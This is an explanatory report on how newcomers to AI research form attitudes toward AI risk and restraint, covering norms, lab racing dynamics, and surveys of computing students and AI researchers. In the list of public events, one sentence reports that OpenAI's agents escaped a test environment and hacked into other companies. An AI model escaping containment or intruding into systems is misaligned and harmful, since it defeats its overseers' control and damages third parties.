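# How new scientists and engineers form attitudes toward AI risk and restraint

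## What is a norm of restraint, and how could a newcomer acquire one?

Scientists and engineers sometimes decline to do work they are able to do, because they think it could cause harm. Physicists have turned down weapons funding, biologists have paused experiments, and some AI companies have published conditions under which they would withhold a model. People who join these fields bring their own opinions, but they also learn what their colleagues fear, what they refuse to do and what they don't worry about. In any field, it is hard to establish how much the profession changes its recruits and how much it attracts people who already think alike. The question has some urgency for artificial intelligence, because some of the people building it regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

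### Restraint, alone or together

Restraint means choosing not to do, fund, publish or speed up technical work because of its possible harm, or accepting outside limits on it. A newcomer might meet it in several forms:

- refusing a project or its money, as the physicists did who pledged in 1985 and 1986 to take no missile defence funds
- delaying work until some test or safeguard is ready, or joining a moratorium, which is an agreed temporary halt
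- withholding a paper, a dataset or a trained model from publication
- accepting outside rules, such as a licence or an inspection
- backing a slowdown that would bind everybody

The sacrifice involved varies a lot. A doctoral student who turns down a grant may lose a thesis topic, while someone who signs a petition that a thousand colleagues have already signed gives up little.

Whether a decision counts as restraint also depends on its motive. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that people delayed or dropped, but only some of them fit the definition. The United States ended its Vietnam-era weather control programmes because of treaties, which counts. English inventors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, which is an odder case. France dropped hovertrains because of conflicts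 of interest within the state elite, which doesn't count because nobody was holding back. Maas concedes that the real reasons are often hard to recover. Likewise, a graduate who avoids military work because it pays badly has not shown restraint.

Restraint is unilateral when one person, company or country holds back whatever the others do, and collective when all hold back together. The difference is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle of game theory. Suppose two AI labs each choose to slow down or to race, with these invented payoffs (lab A's first, then lab B's):

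| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing.

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, describe their own position in much these terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy in 2023 that, as Semafor described it, committed the company to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It gave three reasons for the change: its tests of dangerous capabilities were giving ambiguous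 results, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. In June it called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A critic could call this move from a solo pledge to a proposed joint one convenient, since a pause that needs everyone's consent doesn't bind the company until everyone gives it. But a sincere company caught in the dilemma would do the same, so the behaviour alone can't settle whether Anthropic is sincere.

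The same distinction applies to staff. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Someone could sign the petition and still oppose a slowdown at their own employer without contradiction. The signatures are also weaker evidence of defiance than they look, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

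### What turns restraint into a norm

A norm of restraint is a shared expectation that members of a field will hold back from certain work, with some social or formal penalty for those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people comply when they believe both that others comply and that others think everyone ought to. A young researcher may privately consider a line of work reckless but do it anyway after seeing that all the senior researchers do.

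A norm can change the payoffs in the table. If racing brings a lab a penalty of more than 1, through lost recruits, public contempt or fines, slowing becomes its better choice whatever the rival does. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and punishing people is a burden, so each onlooker would rather leave it to someone else.

People also misjudge what their peers think. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Researchers in a laboratory could similarly each favour caution while supposing that the others do not. A newcomer would then learn to keep quiet about caution without learning that the others favour it.

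How does the newcomer come to follow the norm at all? The theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews give different answers, and they come apart when a researcher moves from a cautious laboratory to a hasty one:

- On Talcott Parsons's theory, people internalise norms until breaking them brings guilt. The researcher's caution should survive the move.
- Social identity theorists hold that people conform because they see themselves as members of a group. The caution should fade once the researcher identifies with the new laboratory.
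- If people comply only to avoid penalties, it should stop when the penalties stop.
- Bicchieri treats a learned norm as a default habit, which lasts until keeping it becomes plainly too expensive.

Parsons's version is weak as a general theory, since people pick up new norms fairly easily when their status changes, for instance from student to faculty. The penalty theory does not easily explain why people follow norms when nobody can catch them. Bicchieri's theory seems the most plausible of the four for a technical career. Surveys inside a single laboratory could hardly test it, but a study that follows people as they change employers might.

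### Believing, ranking and giving something up

A norm concerns what people expect of one another, while a risk attitude is one person's beliefs about how likely and how bad a harm is, together with the priority they give it. Surveys often fail to distinguish between believing that a harm is likely, ranking it above other concerns, and being willing to give something up because of it.

People can easily believe that a risk is serious without ranking it as a priority. In a poll of voters that The Argument published, a quarter thought that humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The form of the question can widen such gaps. A prompted question names a risk and asks people to rate it, which encourages them to express concern, while an open question lets them name whatever worries them.

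To measure willingness to accept restraint, a poll question has to state what might be lost. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* polled 1,741 registered American voters this way in February 2026 and found that they preferred rules on AI even at the risk of losing the country's lead. This is better than asking whether people are worried, although respondents were asked about a loss to the country and gave up nothing themselves by answering.

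AI researchers have answered both kinds of question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked them for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%. The survey also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and about 35% wanted it slower while 38% wanted it faster. One answer can't substitute for the other, because two people who both estimate a 5% chance of extinction may disagree about whether it is an emergency or a risk worth taking for the benefits.

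There is a further reason why worry need not lead to restraint. Write *p* for the probability of the harm, *H* for its badness, *C* for the cost of holding back, and Δ*p* for the amount by which one's own holding back would lower *p*. Someone who weighs consequences in this way will hold back when

Δ*p* × *H* > *C*

and *p* itself does not appear. An engineer may put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still refuse nothing, on the view that a rival would finish the same work a month later and Δ*p* is therefore close to zero. A collective agreement makes Δ*p* larger, which is why an engineer like this might back one. Others refuse on principle, whatever the sum comes to.

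### Changed minds or different people

Professional socialisation is the process by which newcomers take on the values, habits and identity of a profession. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, a study of engineering students, lists the settings in which it happens, from classes and internships to hall talk and friendships. For attitudes to AI risk, the candidate channels are these:

- *Courses* can put risk on the syllabus or leave it off, and students may infer from this what belongs to the job.
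- *Arguments and media*, such as books, papers and podcasts, can reach people before they have entered the field.
- *Peers* are the newcomer's main evidence of what others do and approve of.
- *Supervisors* hand out projects and write references.
- *Employers* hire, pay and set release rules. They also know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not.
- *Funders' rules* can change conduct directly, whether or not anyone's opinion follows.
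- *Public events* reach everyone at once. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported.

The rival explanation to all seven is selection, in which groups differ because different people enter or leave them, not because anyone changed their mind. Its effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The two surveys differed somewhat in wording and date, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

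The evidence is clearer for economics students, who tend to be more self-interested and more conservative than their peers. Many people blame the teaching. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a test of this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. At the start and end of a semester, the team surveyed 207 students taking either intermediate microeconomics or a nutrition course, and had them play games for real money. In the first week, the microeconomics students already favored markets much more than the nutrition students did, and were slightly less generous. Over the semester, their views changed about as much as the nutrition students' did, except possibly on immigration. Comparing the groups only at the end would have made the earlier differences look like effects of the course. A whole degree might still have more effect than one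 semester.

Departures can change a group's attitudes as much as recruitment can. Suppose an AI company hires 100 people, 50 of whom are worried about the technology. Over five years, 25 of the worried recruits and 5 of the others resign. The share who are worried falls from 50% to 36% (25 of the remaining 70), even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Age, period and cohort

Comparisons of young and old run into a related difficulty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a 2026 survey finds that 60% of 25-year-old programmers want AI development to slow, against 40% of 50-year-olds. The gap could be an age effect, which comes from the stage of life or career. In that case, people worry more in their twenties and will worry less once they have a position to protect. Or it could be a cohort effect, which comes from the years in which a group was trained. In that case, people who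 trained in the 2020s learned a fear that those who trained around 2000 did not, and they will keep it. A period effect, which comes from events that affect everyone at once, may also have raised both figures, but detecting it would require an earlier survey.

A single survey can't separate the effects of age from those of generation, because people of the same age were born at about the same time. In a 2026 survey, all the 25-year-olds were born around 2001 and all the 50-year-olds around 1976, so there are no 25-year-olds from another generation to compare them with. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends repeated surveys, ideally over at least 50 years, so that researchers can compare 25-year-olds in 2020 with 25-year-olds in 2000 and 1980. Surveys on AI risk don't cover nearly that long a period.

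Even a long run leaves some of the ambiguity in place. Say that somebody repeats the invented survey in 2051:

| Survey year | Aged 25 | Aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% (born 2001) | 40% (born 1976) |
| 2051 | 80% (born 2026) | 60% (born 2001) |

The table fits two explanations equally well. One is a pure cohort effect, since people born in 2001 gave the same answer at both ages and each generation sits 20 points above the one before. The other is that everyone loses 20 points between 25 and 50, while events between the two surveys push everyone up by 20. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, generalizes this. If the straight-line effects of age, period and cohort are *A*, *P* and *C*, then *A* + *v*, *P* − *v* and *C* + *v* fit the same data exactly, for any number *v*. No statistical technique can find *v*, so the analyst has to assume something from outside the data. Bell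 complains that many methods hide this assumption.

The problem affects only steady trends. A sudden jump at every age in a single year shows up in repeated surveys, and that is the pattern one would expect if a dramatic public event had changed attitudes across a field.

Unlike repeated surveys of fresh samples, panels question the same people each time, so they can show whether individuals changed their views or the group's membership changed. With three rounds, they can also separate lasting change from temporary fluctuation. If people revise their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if they fluctuate around a fixed view, the first two should predict the third equally well. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a test based on this idea to 536 sets of answers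 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Settled views were the better explanation for 71% of the sets, and only 16% showed good evidence of lasting change. Where lasting change occurred, it seemed to follow major public events.

That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reshape a profession through its newcomers, but Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) found strong evidence of lasting change as people move through life. The changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. An earlier analysis, Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found lasting change somewhat more likely among younger people and on high-profile issues. New entrants to AI are mostly young and AI risk is a very high-profile issue, so they may be more open to persuasion than the 71% suggests.

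### What evidence would show that a channel changed minds

A convincing study needs to measure newcomers' attitudes before and after they meet the channel, and it needs a comparison group. Suppose 40% of a company's recruits back a slowdown in their first week and 55% do a year later, while classmates who took jobs elsewhere go from 40% to 50%. Ten of the fifteen points then probably came from something both groups experienced, and about five from the company. Groups that differ at the outset may also diverge for reasons unrelated to the company. Random assignment would address that problem, but graduates aren't randomly assigned to AI companies.

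The remaining requirement is a record of who left and what they thought at the time. Cech followed only students who started and stayed in engineering, and a company that surveys its current staff also misses the people who left. A few resignations among the people least worried about AI could account for all of those five points.

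## What do computing students believe about AI risk?

Most computing students have not yet had an employer, a research supervisor or a funder, so surveys of them come close to measuring recruits' attitudes before the profession shapes them. The surveys still come a little late, because the students have already chosen the subject and taken some of its courses. Most surveys with questions about risk date from 2024. Most of the students use AI tools, even though they express a good deal of worry about privacy, misinformation and misuse when a questionnaire names those harms. Few mention extinction unprompted, but many give a high probability of catastrophe when asked for an estimate.

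### Naming a risk and recognising it in use

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied whether students' worries carry over into practice. They surveyed 139 people, nearly all students, between November 2024 and February 2025. Three-quarters were graduate students. Forty-eight people were in computer science and 68 in data science or data analytics, mostly from one private American university. The other 23 came from fields such as game design, psychology and biology, and joined through a link that participants shared with people they knew.

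One part of the questionnaire named twelve risks and asked how much each concerned the student, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Another part described ten AI applications without mentioning what might go wrong. For each application, students rated how risky it seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it, again from 1 to 5. Ten of the named risks have a rough counterpart among the applications:

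| Named risk | Concern | Application | Perceived risk | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4.01 | Public surveillance | 2.90 | 3.42 |
| Privacy | 3.98 | Smart-home assistant | 3.14 | 3.44 |
| Misinformation | 3.95 | Personalised news feed | 3.29 | 3.17 |
| Security flaws | 3.83 | Financial adviser | 3.07 | 3.22 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats | 3.45 | 2.95 |
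| Lack of transparency | 3.81 | Medical diagnosis | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | Factory automation | 2.82 | 3.55 |
| Psychological effects | 3.63 | Assistant that manages daily tasks | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Social inequality | 3.55 | Learning platform that adapts to the pupil | 2.43 | 3.86 |
| Bias | 3.37 | Ranking of job applicants | 3.10 | 3.31 |

The score fell in every row, and only the drop for bias was small enough to plausibly be due to chance. Across the whole questionnaire, scores averaged 3.70 for named risks and 2.98 for the applications. Yu and colleagues conclude that students know the names of the risks but often fail to notice them in a realistic setting.

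That may be right, but the two parts of the questionnaire cover different things. Concern about job displacement covers a whole economy, while the matching item describes automation in one industry. A student could worry a great deal about inequality and still reasonably see little danger in software that adjusts lessons to the pupil. Ratings dropped most for inequality and psychological effects, which were matched with the two applications that sound most harmless. No experts rated the ten applications, so we can't tell whether a rating of 2.4 reflects complacency or sound judgment. Asking students to write down what could go wrong with each system would have tested more directly whether they recognized the risks.

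Differences between specialisms are harder to interpret. Across the twelve named risks, computer science students averaged 3.98, data students 3.69 and everyone else 3.15, and both technical groups scored significantly higher than the rest. Their extra concern disappeared when the questionnaire described applications without naming the risks. Computer science students then averaged 3.14, data students 2.83 and the others 3.11, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = .148). These figures don't support the claim in the study's abstract that technical students showed "lower recognition of risks in applied scenarios", although they were significantly more willing to adopt the applications.

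Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity with AI gives people a feeling of control over it. People who like AI are also more likely to enrol in a degree about it, which would produce the same pattern. The technical students might also know better what the systems are good for. The survey can do little to separate these explanations, because its comparison group had only 23 people, recruited partly through acquaintances.

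The survey's closest measure of restraint is willingness to adopt. Across the ten applications, average willingness falls almost in a straight line as average perceived risk rises (correlation −0.96). This suggests that people hold back more from what they see as dangerous, although the correlation compares applications, not students. Even the drones scored 2.95 for willingness, just under the middle of the scale. Men and women perceived about the same amount of risk, but men were somewhat more willing to adopt (3.55 against 3.26), so perceived risk evidently isn't the only factor. Adopting a system is also different from building one, since an engineer might refuse to have a smart-home assistant in the house and still take a job designing them.

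### Worried and enthusiastic

Students can worry about AI while liking it. For *Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*, Weichert and Eldardiry surveyed an undergraduate machine learning course at a large public American university in April and May 2024. Of the 50 students, 41 responded, encouraged by a little extra credit. The sample is small, but the 82% response rate means it doesn't consist only of people who find AI ethics interesting.

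In that class, 78% thought that future AI tools would bring more benefits than drawbacks, and 76% worried about the ethical impact of future AI, so at least roughly half of the class must have held both views. Fewer students (58%) worried about the ethical impact of current AI. But "ethical impact" is vague, and one student may have been thinking of biased hiring software and another of killer robots.

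Only 42% of the same students agreed that most developers design their AI systems with ethics in mind, and nearly a third disagreed. It seems many of them were about to enter the profession without expecting much restraint from it. *Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) describes a larger survey that followed in autumn 2024, with 117 students and 13 interviews.

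Engineering students at the Colorado School of Mines were similarly relaxed about the ethics of their own AI use. For *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), Ovi, Fierro and Smith emailed the whole university in September 2024 and analysed 862 responses, from a student body of about 7,600. Asked to pick up to three top concerns about generative AI, 73% chose misinformation, 54% dishonest use and 34% biased training data. But when students who used chatbots rated the ethics of their own use from 1 to 7, the most common answer was 7 (completely ethical).

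Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that undergraduates at Dartmouth College and elsewhere in the United States reported far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. Some students may be hiding their own misuse, or they may be overestimating their peers' misuse. If they are overestimating it, new students could adopt lax standards from classmates who are more careful than they seem.

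The Mines team had also surveyed students in May 2023, and the later survey repeated one question about attitudes word for word. The median rating of AI's effect on the student's own field fell from 7 to 6 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 10 (extremely beneficial), even though students used chatbots more over the same period. Individual students may not have changed their minds, because the two surveys drew separate samples, and students in their first year at Mines made up 28% of the first and 37% of the second.

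### Putting a number on catastrophe

The Mines questionnaire is unusual in covering catastrophe as well as everyday harms. It introduced students to "P(doom)", an informal term in AI safety for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will have catastrophic consequences. All 862 students rated how important it is to consider P(doom) when using or developing AI. The average rating was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 62% chose 5 or higher.

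An optional question then asked students to estimate the chance of catastrophe, from 0 (no chance) to 100 (certain catastrophe). The 664 who answered gave an average of 46.7. This is far higher than the AI researchers' median of 5%, but the researchers were asked about existential risk. The definition given to the Mines students referred only to "catastrophic outcomes", which could include mass unemployment or an internet full of fakes, and it set no deadline.

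Ovi and colleagues describe the student body as polarised because the answers clustered around 21 and 61. A graph of the answers shows two humps, and the team confirmed them with a test of kurtosis, a statistic that describes the shape of a distribution. However, a flat distribution can also pass that test. If students had picked numbers at random between 0 and 100, their answers would have averaged about 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 29. The real answers averaged 46.7, with a standard deviation of 28. Some students surely had considered opinions, but others had probably never thought about the question and put down whatever number felt right.

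The team grouped computer science with electrical engineering and applied mathematics, and found no significant relationship between a student's department group and their P(doom). Gender and degree level had no significant relationship with it either, but students of higher socioeconomic status gave lower estimates.

### Extinction, with and without a prompt

In April 2024, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues invited all Harvard undergraduates to answer prompted and open questions for their *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). They received 326 responses and kept 273, after discarding those from students who failed a trick question about alien abduction. About 40% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers took this wording from a sentence published in 2023 by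 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation.

The survey also asked an open question about students' biggest concerns for the future of generative AI. The team sorted the replies by hand:

| Concern | Number |
|---|---|
| Job loss | 44 |
| Overreliance | 17 |
| Misinformation | 16 |
| Misuse | 13 |
| Inequality | 11 |
| Extinction | 9 |
| Bias | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 21 |

Extinction accounts for 9 of 134, or about 7%. If the questions appeared in the order the report prints them, students had read the sentence about extinction shortly before the open question, yet few mentioned it. One reason may be that the open question asked about *generative* AI, which would make most people think of chatbots. Job loss was also a more personal concern, and around 45% of students worried that AI would damage their own career plans.

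In the Harvard report, the 98 respondents who had taken a computer science class on AI or machine learning were more likely than the other 175 to agree with the statement on extinction, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). They also tended to expect AI to overtake humans sooner. The classes may not have caused these differences, because students who already took powerful AI seriously had more reason to sign up.

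Two of the report's four authors belonged to Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which may have influenced who responded and what the survey asked. Computer science students were also overrepresented. If anything, both factors would tend to raise agreement, so 40% is probably not an underestimate for Harvard in 2024.

The Harvard undergraduates were less likely to agree than other groups that answered the same item. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, 30 points more than the undergraduates. Among the self-selected audience at the event, held in March 2026, 93% agreed before it started, but only 13 of the 89 were students. The undergraduates could choose "neutral", which could explain some of their gap with the voters, because a poll without that option would get more agreement from people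 with no firm view. Still, these results give no sign that students at an elite university were more alarmed than the general public.

### Elite students in China

In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, nine questions in April 2024. The survey was open to students of any subject. Among respondents, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

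In another question, these students ranked the risks *of AI*, and existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. When lower choices were counted too, it came third, behind misinformation. The two rankings are compatible, since someone can think AI is an unlikely cause of extinction and still consider extinction one of the worst things AI might do. Reporting either question alone would be misleading.

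This survey also asked about collective restraint. 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, while 43% opposed one. But 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Many students therefore seem to have wanted regulation and cooperation but not a pause. These views are consistent, but we can't tell from students' general support for rules which ones they would accept if those rules got in the way of a project.

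The answers on regulation and cooperation also need more caution than the rest. Both match the Chinese government's preferences, and to get paid, students had to supply their WeChat IDs, which identify them on China's main messaging app. Corvino and Li acknowledge that some students may have given the answers they thought were safe.

Corvino and Li borrowed several of their questions from American polls, but the wording matches better in some cases than in others:

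| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2022–23 | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry little or not at all about AI's effects on their life | 49% | 72% | Same, in translation |
| Rank of AI among causes of extinction | Last | Last | Nearly the same |
| Support a six-month pause | 35% | 51% to 61% | Similar |
| Want government regulation | 85% | 55% to 82% | Varies |

On the most closely matched question, the Chinese students were more worried than American adults, which fits badly with Corvino and Li's conclusion that the students are less concerned about AI. Both groups ranked AI last among causes of extinction, so this ranking is not distinctive to the Chinese students. Support for a pause appears lower in China, but two of the American polls mentioned an open letter from technology leaders calling for one, and that letter was a year old when the Chinese students answered.

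A 2022 Ipsos poll in many countries gives better evidence of a national difference. In China, 78% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States. But the poll covered adults in general, and comparing Chinese students with American adults mixes the effects of nationality, age and education. Comparing students in the two countries would require asking both groups the same questions, and the Harvard and Chinese surveys have no closely matching question on extinction.

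The two surveys also found different links between technical knowledge and the belief that AI will surpass human intelligence. Students at Tsinghua, the more science-focused of the two Chinese universities, reported more familiarity with AI than those at Peking University but were less likely to believe that it would ever surpass human intelligence. At Harvard, students who had taken an AI class were more likely to believe this than those who had not.

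### After the alarm of 2026

All of these answers on catastrophe and extinction predate the public alarm of 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Computing students have probably noticed some of this alarm. A search in December 2026 found no survey from that year that asked them about catastrophic risk, though one may exist.

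Recent student surveys have focused on schoolwork and jobs. More than 94,000 students, faculty and staff of the California State University system answered one in autumn 2025, and KPBS's *Survey finds widespread use, mixed feelings about AI* (2026) describes students who used AI heavily and had mixed feelings about it. Gallup asked college students how AI was affecting their choice of degree and career. Causio and Sheoran's *Perceived Adoption, Calibrated Mistrust, and Career Anxiety* surveyed 119 University of Pennsylvania students in February 2026 at an event for people who build things with AI. That group resembles future AI developers more closely than a general student sample, but the study covered use, trust and job prospects.

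It is therefore hard to know how far the 2024 figures still hold. Repeating the same questions now would leave some doubt, because the survey would reach different students. By 2028 nearly all the 2024 students will have graduated, and their successors will have chosen their subjects after hearing the warnings about AI. Some people who found the warnings persuasive may have avoided computing, and others may have chosen it to work on safety.

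None of the 2024 surveys followed the same students over time, which would help show how their views change. Most were also small or confined to volunteers at one university, so their averages are a poor guide to computing students in general. The study by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon is more promising because it is the first wave of a panel, with samples of Dartmouth students, American college students more broadly, and graduating high school seniors. The seniors are especially useful because some will go on to study computing, and researchers could compare their views before and after. The first wave's main findings concern learning, cheating and careers. Adding the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk to the next wave would take each student only a few seconds.

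## What do AI researchers believe, and do junior ones differ?

Students entering AI research can learn from their new colleagues' opinions what the field considers worth fearing. The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers around the world "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5%.

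O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. The AI Impacts paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, concludes that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". Newcomers who read only the O'Donovan paper would expect less concern about extinction among their colleagues than those who read only the AI Impacts paper.

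### A top worry is not a probability

Both results could come from the same people. Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions:

| Researchers | Chance of extinction or similar | Top worry |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1% | Misuse, misinformation, jobs and so on |
| 50 | 5% | Misuse, misinformation, jobs and so on |
| 3 | 30% | Existential risk |

The median estimate among the 100 researchers is 5%, and only three name existential risk as their top worry. These answers are consistent, because a researcher can give an estimate of 5% and still worry more about something else.

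Few people choose their worries by multiplying probability by harm, so a researcher can sincerely believe in a 5% chance of extinction without naming it, even though 5% of 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths. They may instead name something that is already happening, or something close to their own work. Only 1.4% of the UCL answers mentioned AI's use of energy and resources, though presumably the other researchers also know that data centres use electricity. Even the most common worry, malicious use, appeared in just 10.6% of answers, so the 3% figure for extinction is weaker evidence that researchers dismiss the risk than it first seems.

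The two surveys also agree more about priorities than their headlines suggest. AI Impacts showed 1,345 of its respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share choosing "extreme". Most respondents also thought giving advanced AI the right goals was an important problem, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

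The real figures are harder to reconcile than my invented ones, however. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the researchers' mean estimate as 16.2%, far above the median. The lower half of the sample answered 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least

(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 27.4%

If half of a profession put the chance of extinction at more than one in four on average, it would be odd for only 3% to call it their main worry.

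The way the UCL team sorted the answers may be part of the explanation. The team read 3,718 answers and assigned each up to three of 51 categories. "Existential risk" was one category (3.4%), but "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate. Together they cover at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers fell into several of them. The team might also have put an answer about terrorists using AI to engineer a plague under "malicious use". In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team's main coder, accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

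Not everything in those neighbouring categories concerns extinction, so the true share is probably between 3% and 12%. Even 12% looks low beside an average of 27% in the upper half. The two teams surveyed different samples, which may explain some of the gap. I suspect some respondents also give large probabilities without feeling anything like the alarm those probabilities would warrant.

### How the wording changes the number

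AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question:

| What might cause extinction or a similar outcome | Respondents | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The two rows can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances might cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so when the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, the median jumped from one round number to the next.

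Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of AI's abilities. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the year was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Estimates of small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how a question is presented. In a study by Karger and colleagues that the AI Impacts paper cites, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the lead researcher, Katja Grace, replies that only one study seems to have found this effect, and that people who meant one in a million would more naturally have typed 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't show that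 researchers had a particular number in mind before they took the survey.

### Who answered

The UCL team identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each person $50.

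| | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Started or opened the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

The UCL paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 of the 99,516 researchers invited, or about 4.3%. AI Impacts reports a rate of 15% for its own survey, leaving out 1,607 invitations that bounced and counting people who answered some questions without finishing.

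AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate and for reporting no effort to reduce or measure bias in who replied. It also objects that the UCL team left out a fifth of the completed surveys and was not open about how it chose its population. The 2026 paper answers the last complaint by describing the selection in detail. It also explains that the team kept only surveys from people who clicked "yes" on a consent form, which would mean that about 1,000 people finished without doing so.

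A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that some self-selection is likely. AI Impacts at least checked for it by comparing public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. This check can't directly detect differences of opinion, but AI Impacts has the stronger case for its sampling.

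### The charge of alarmism

O'Donovan and colleagues object mainly to AI Impacts' questions, and less to its sample. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what counts as a risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The complaint about other risks is only partly fair, since AI Impacts asked about eleven scenarios and let people add their own. The complaint about forecasting is stronger, since AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, and defends them mainly as evidence that many people in the field are not confident of safety.

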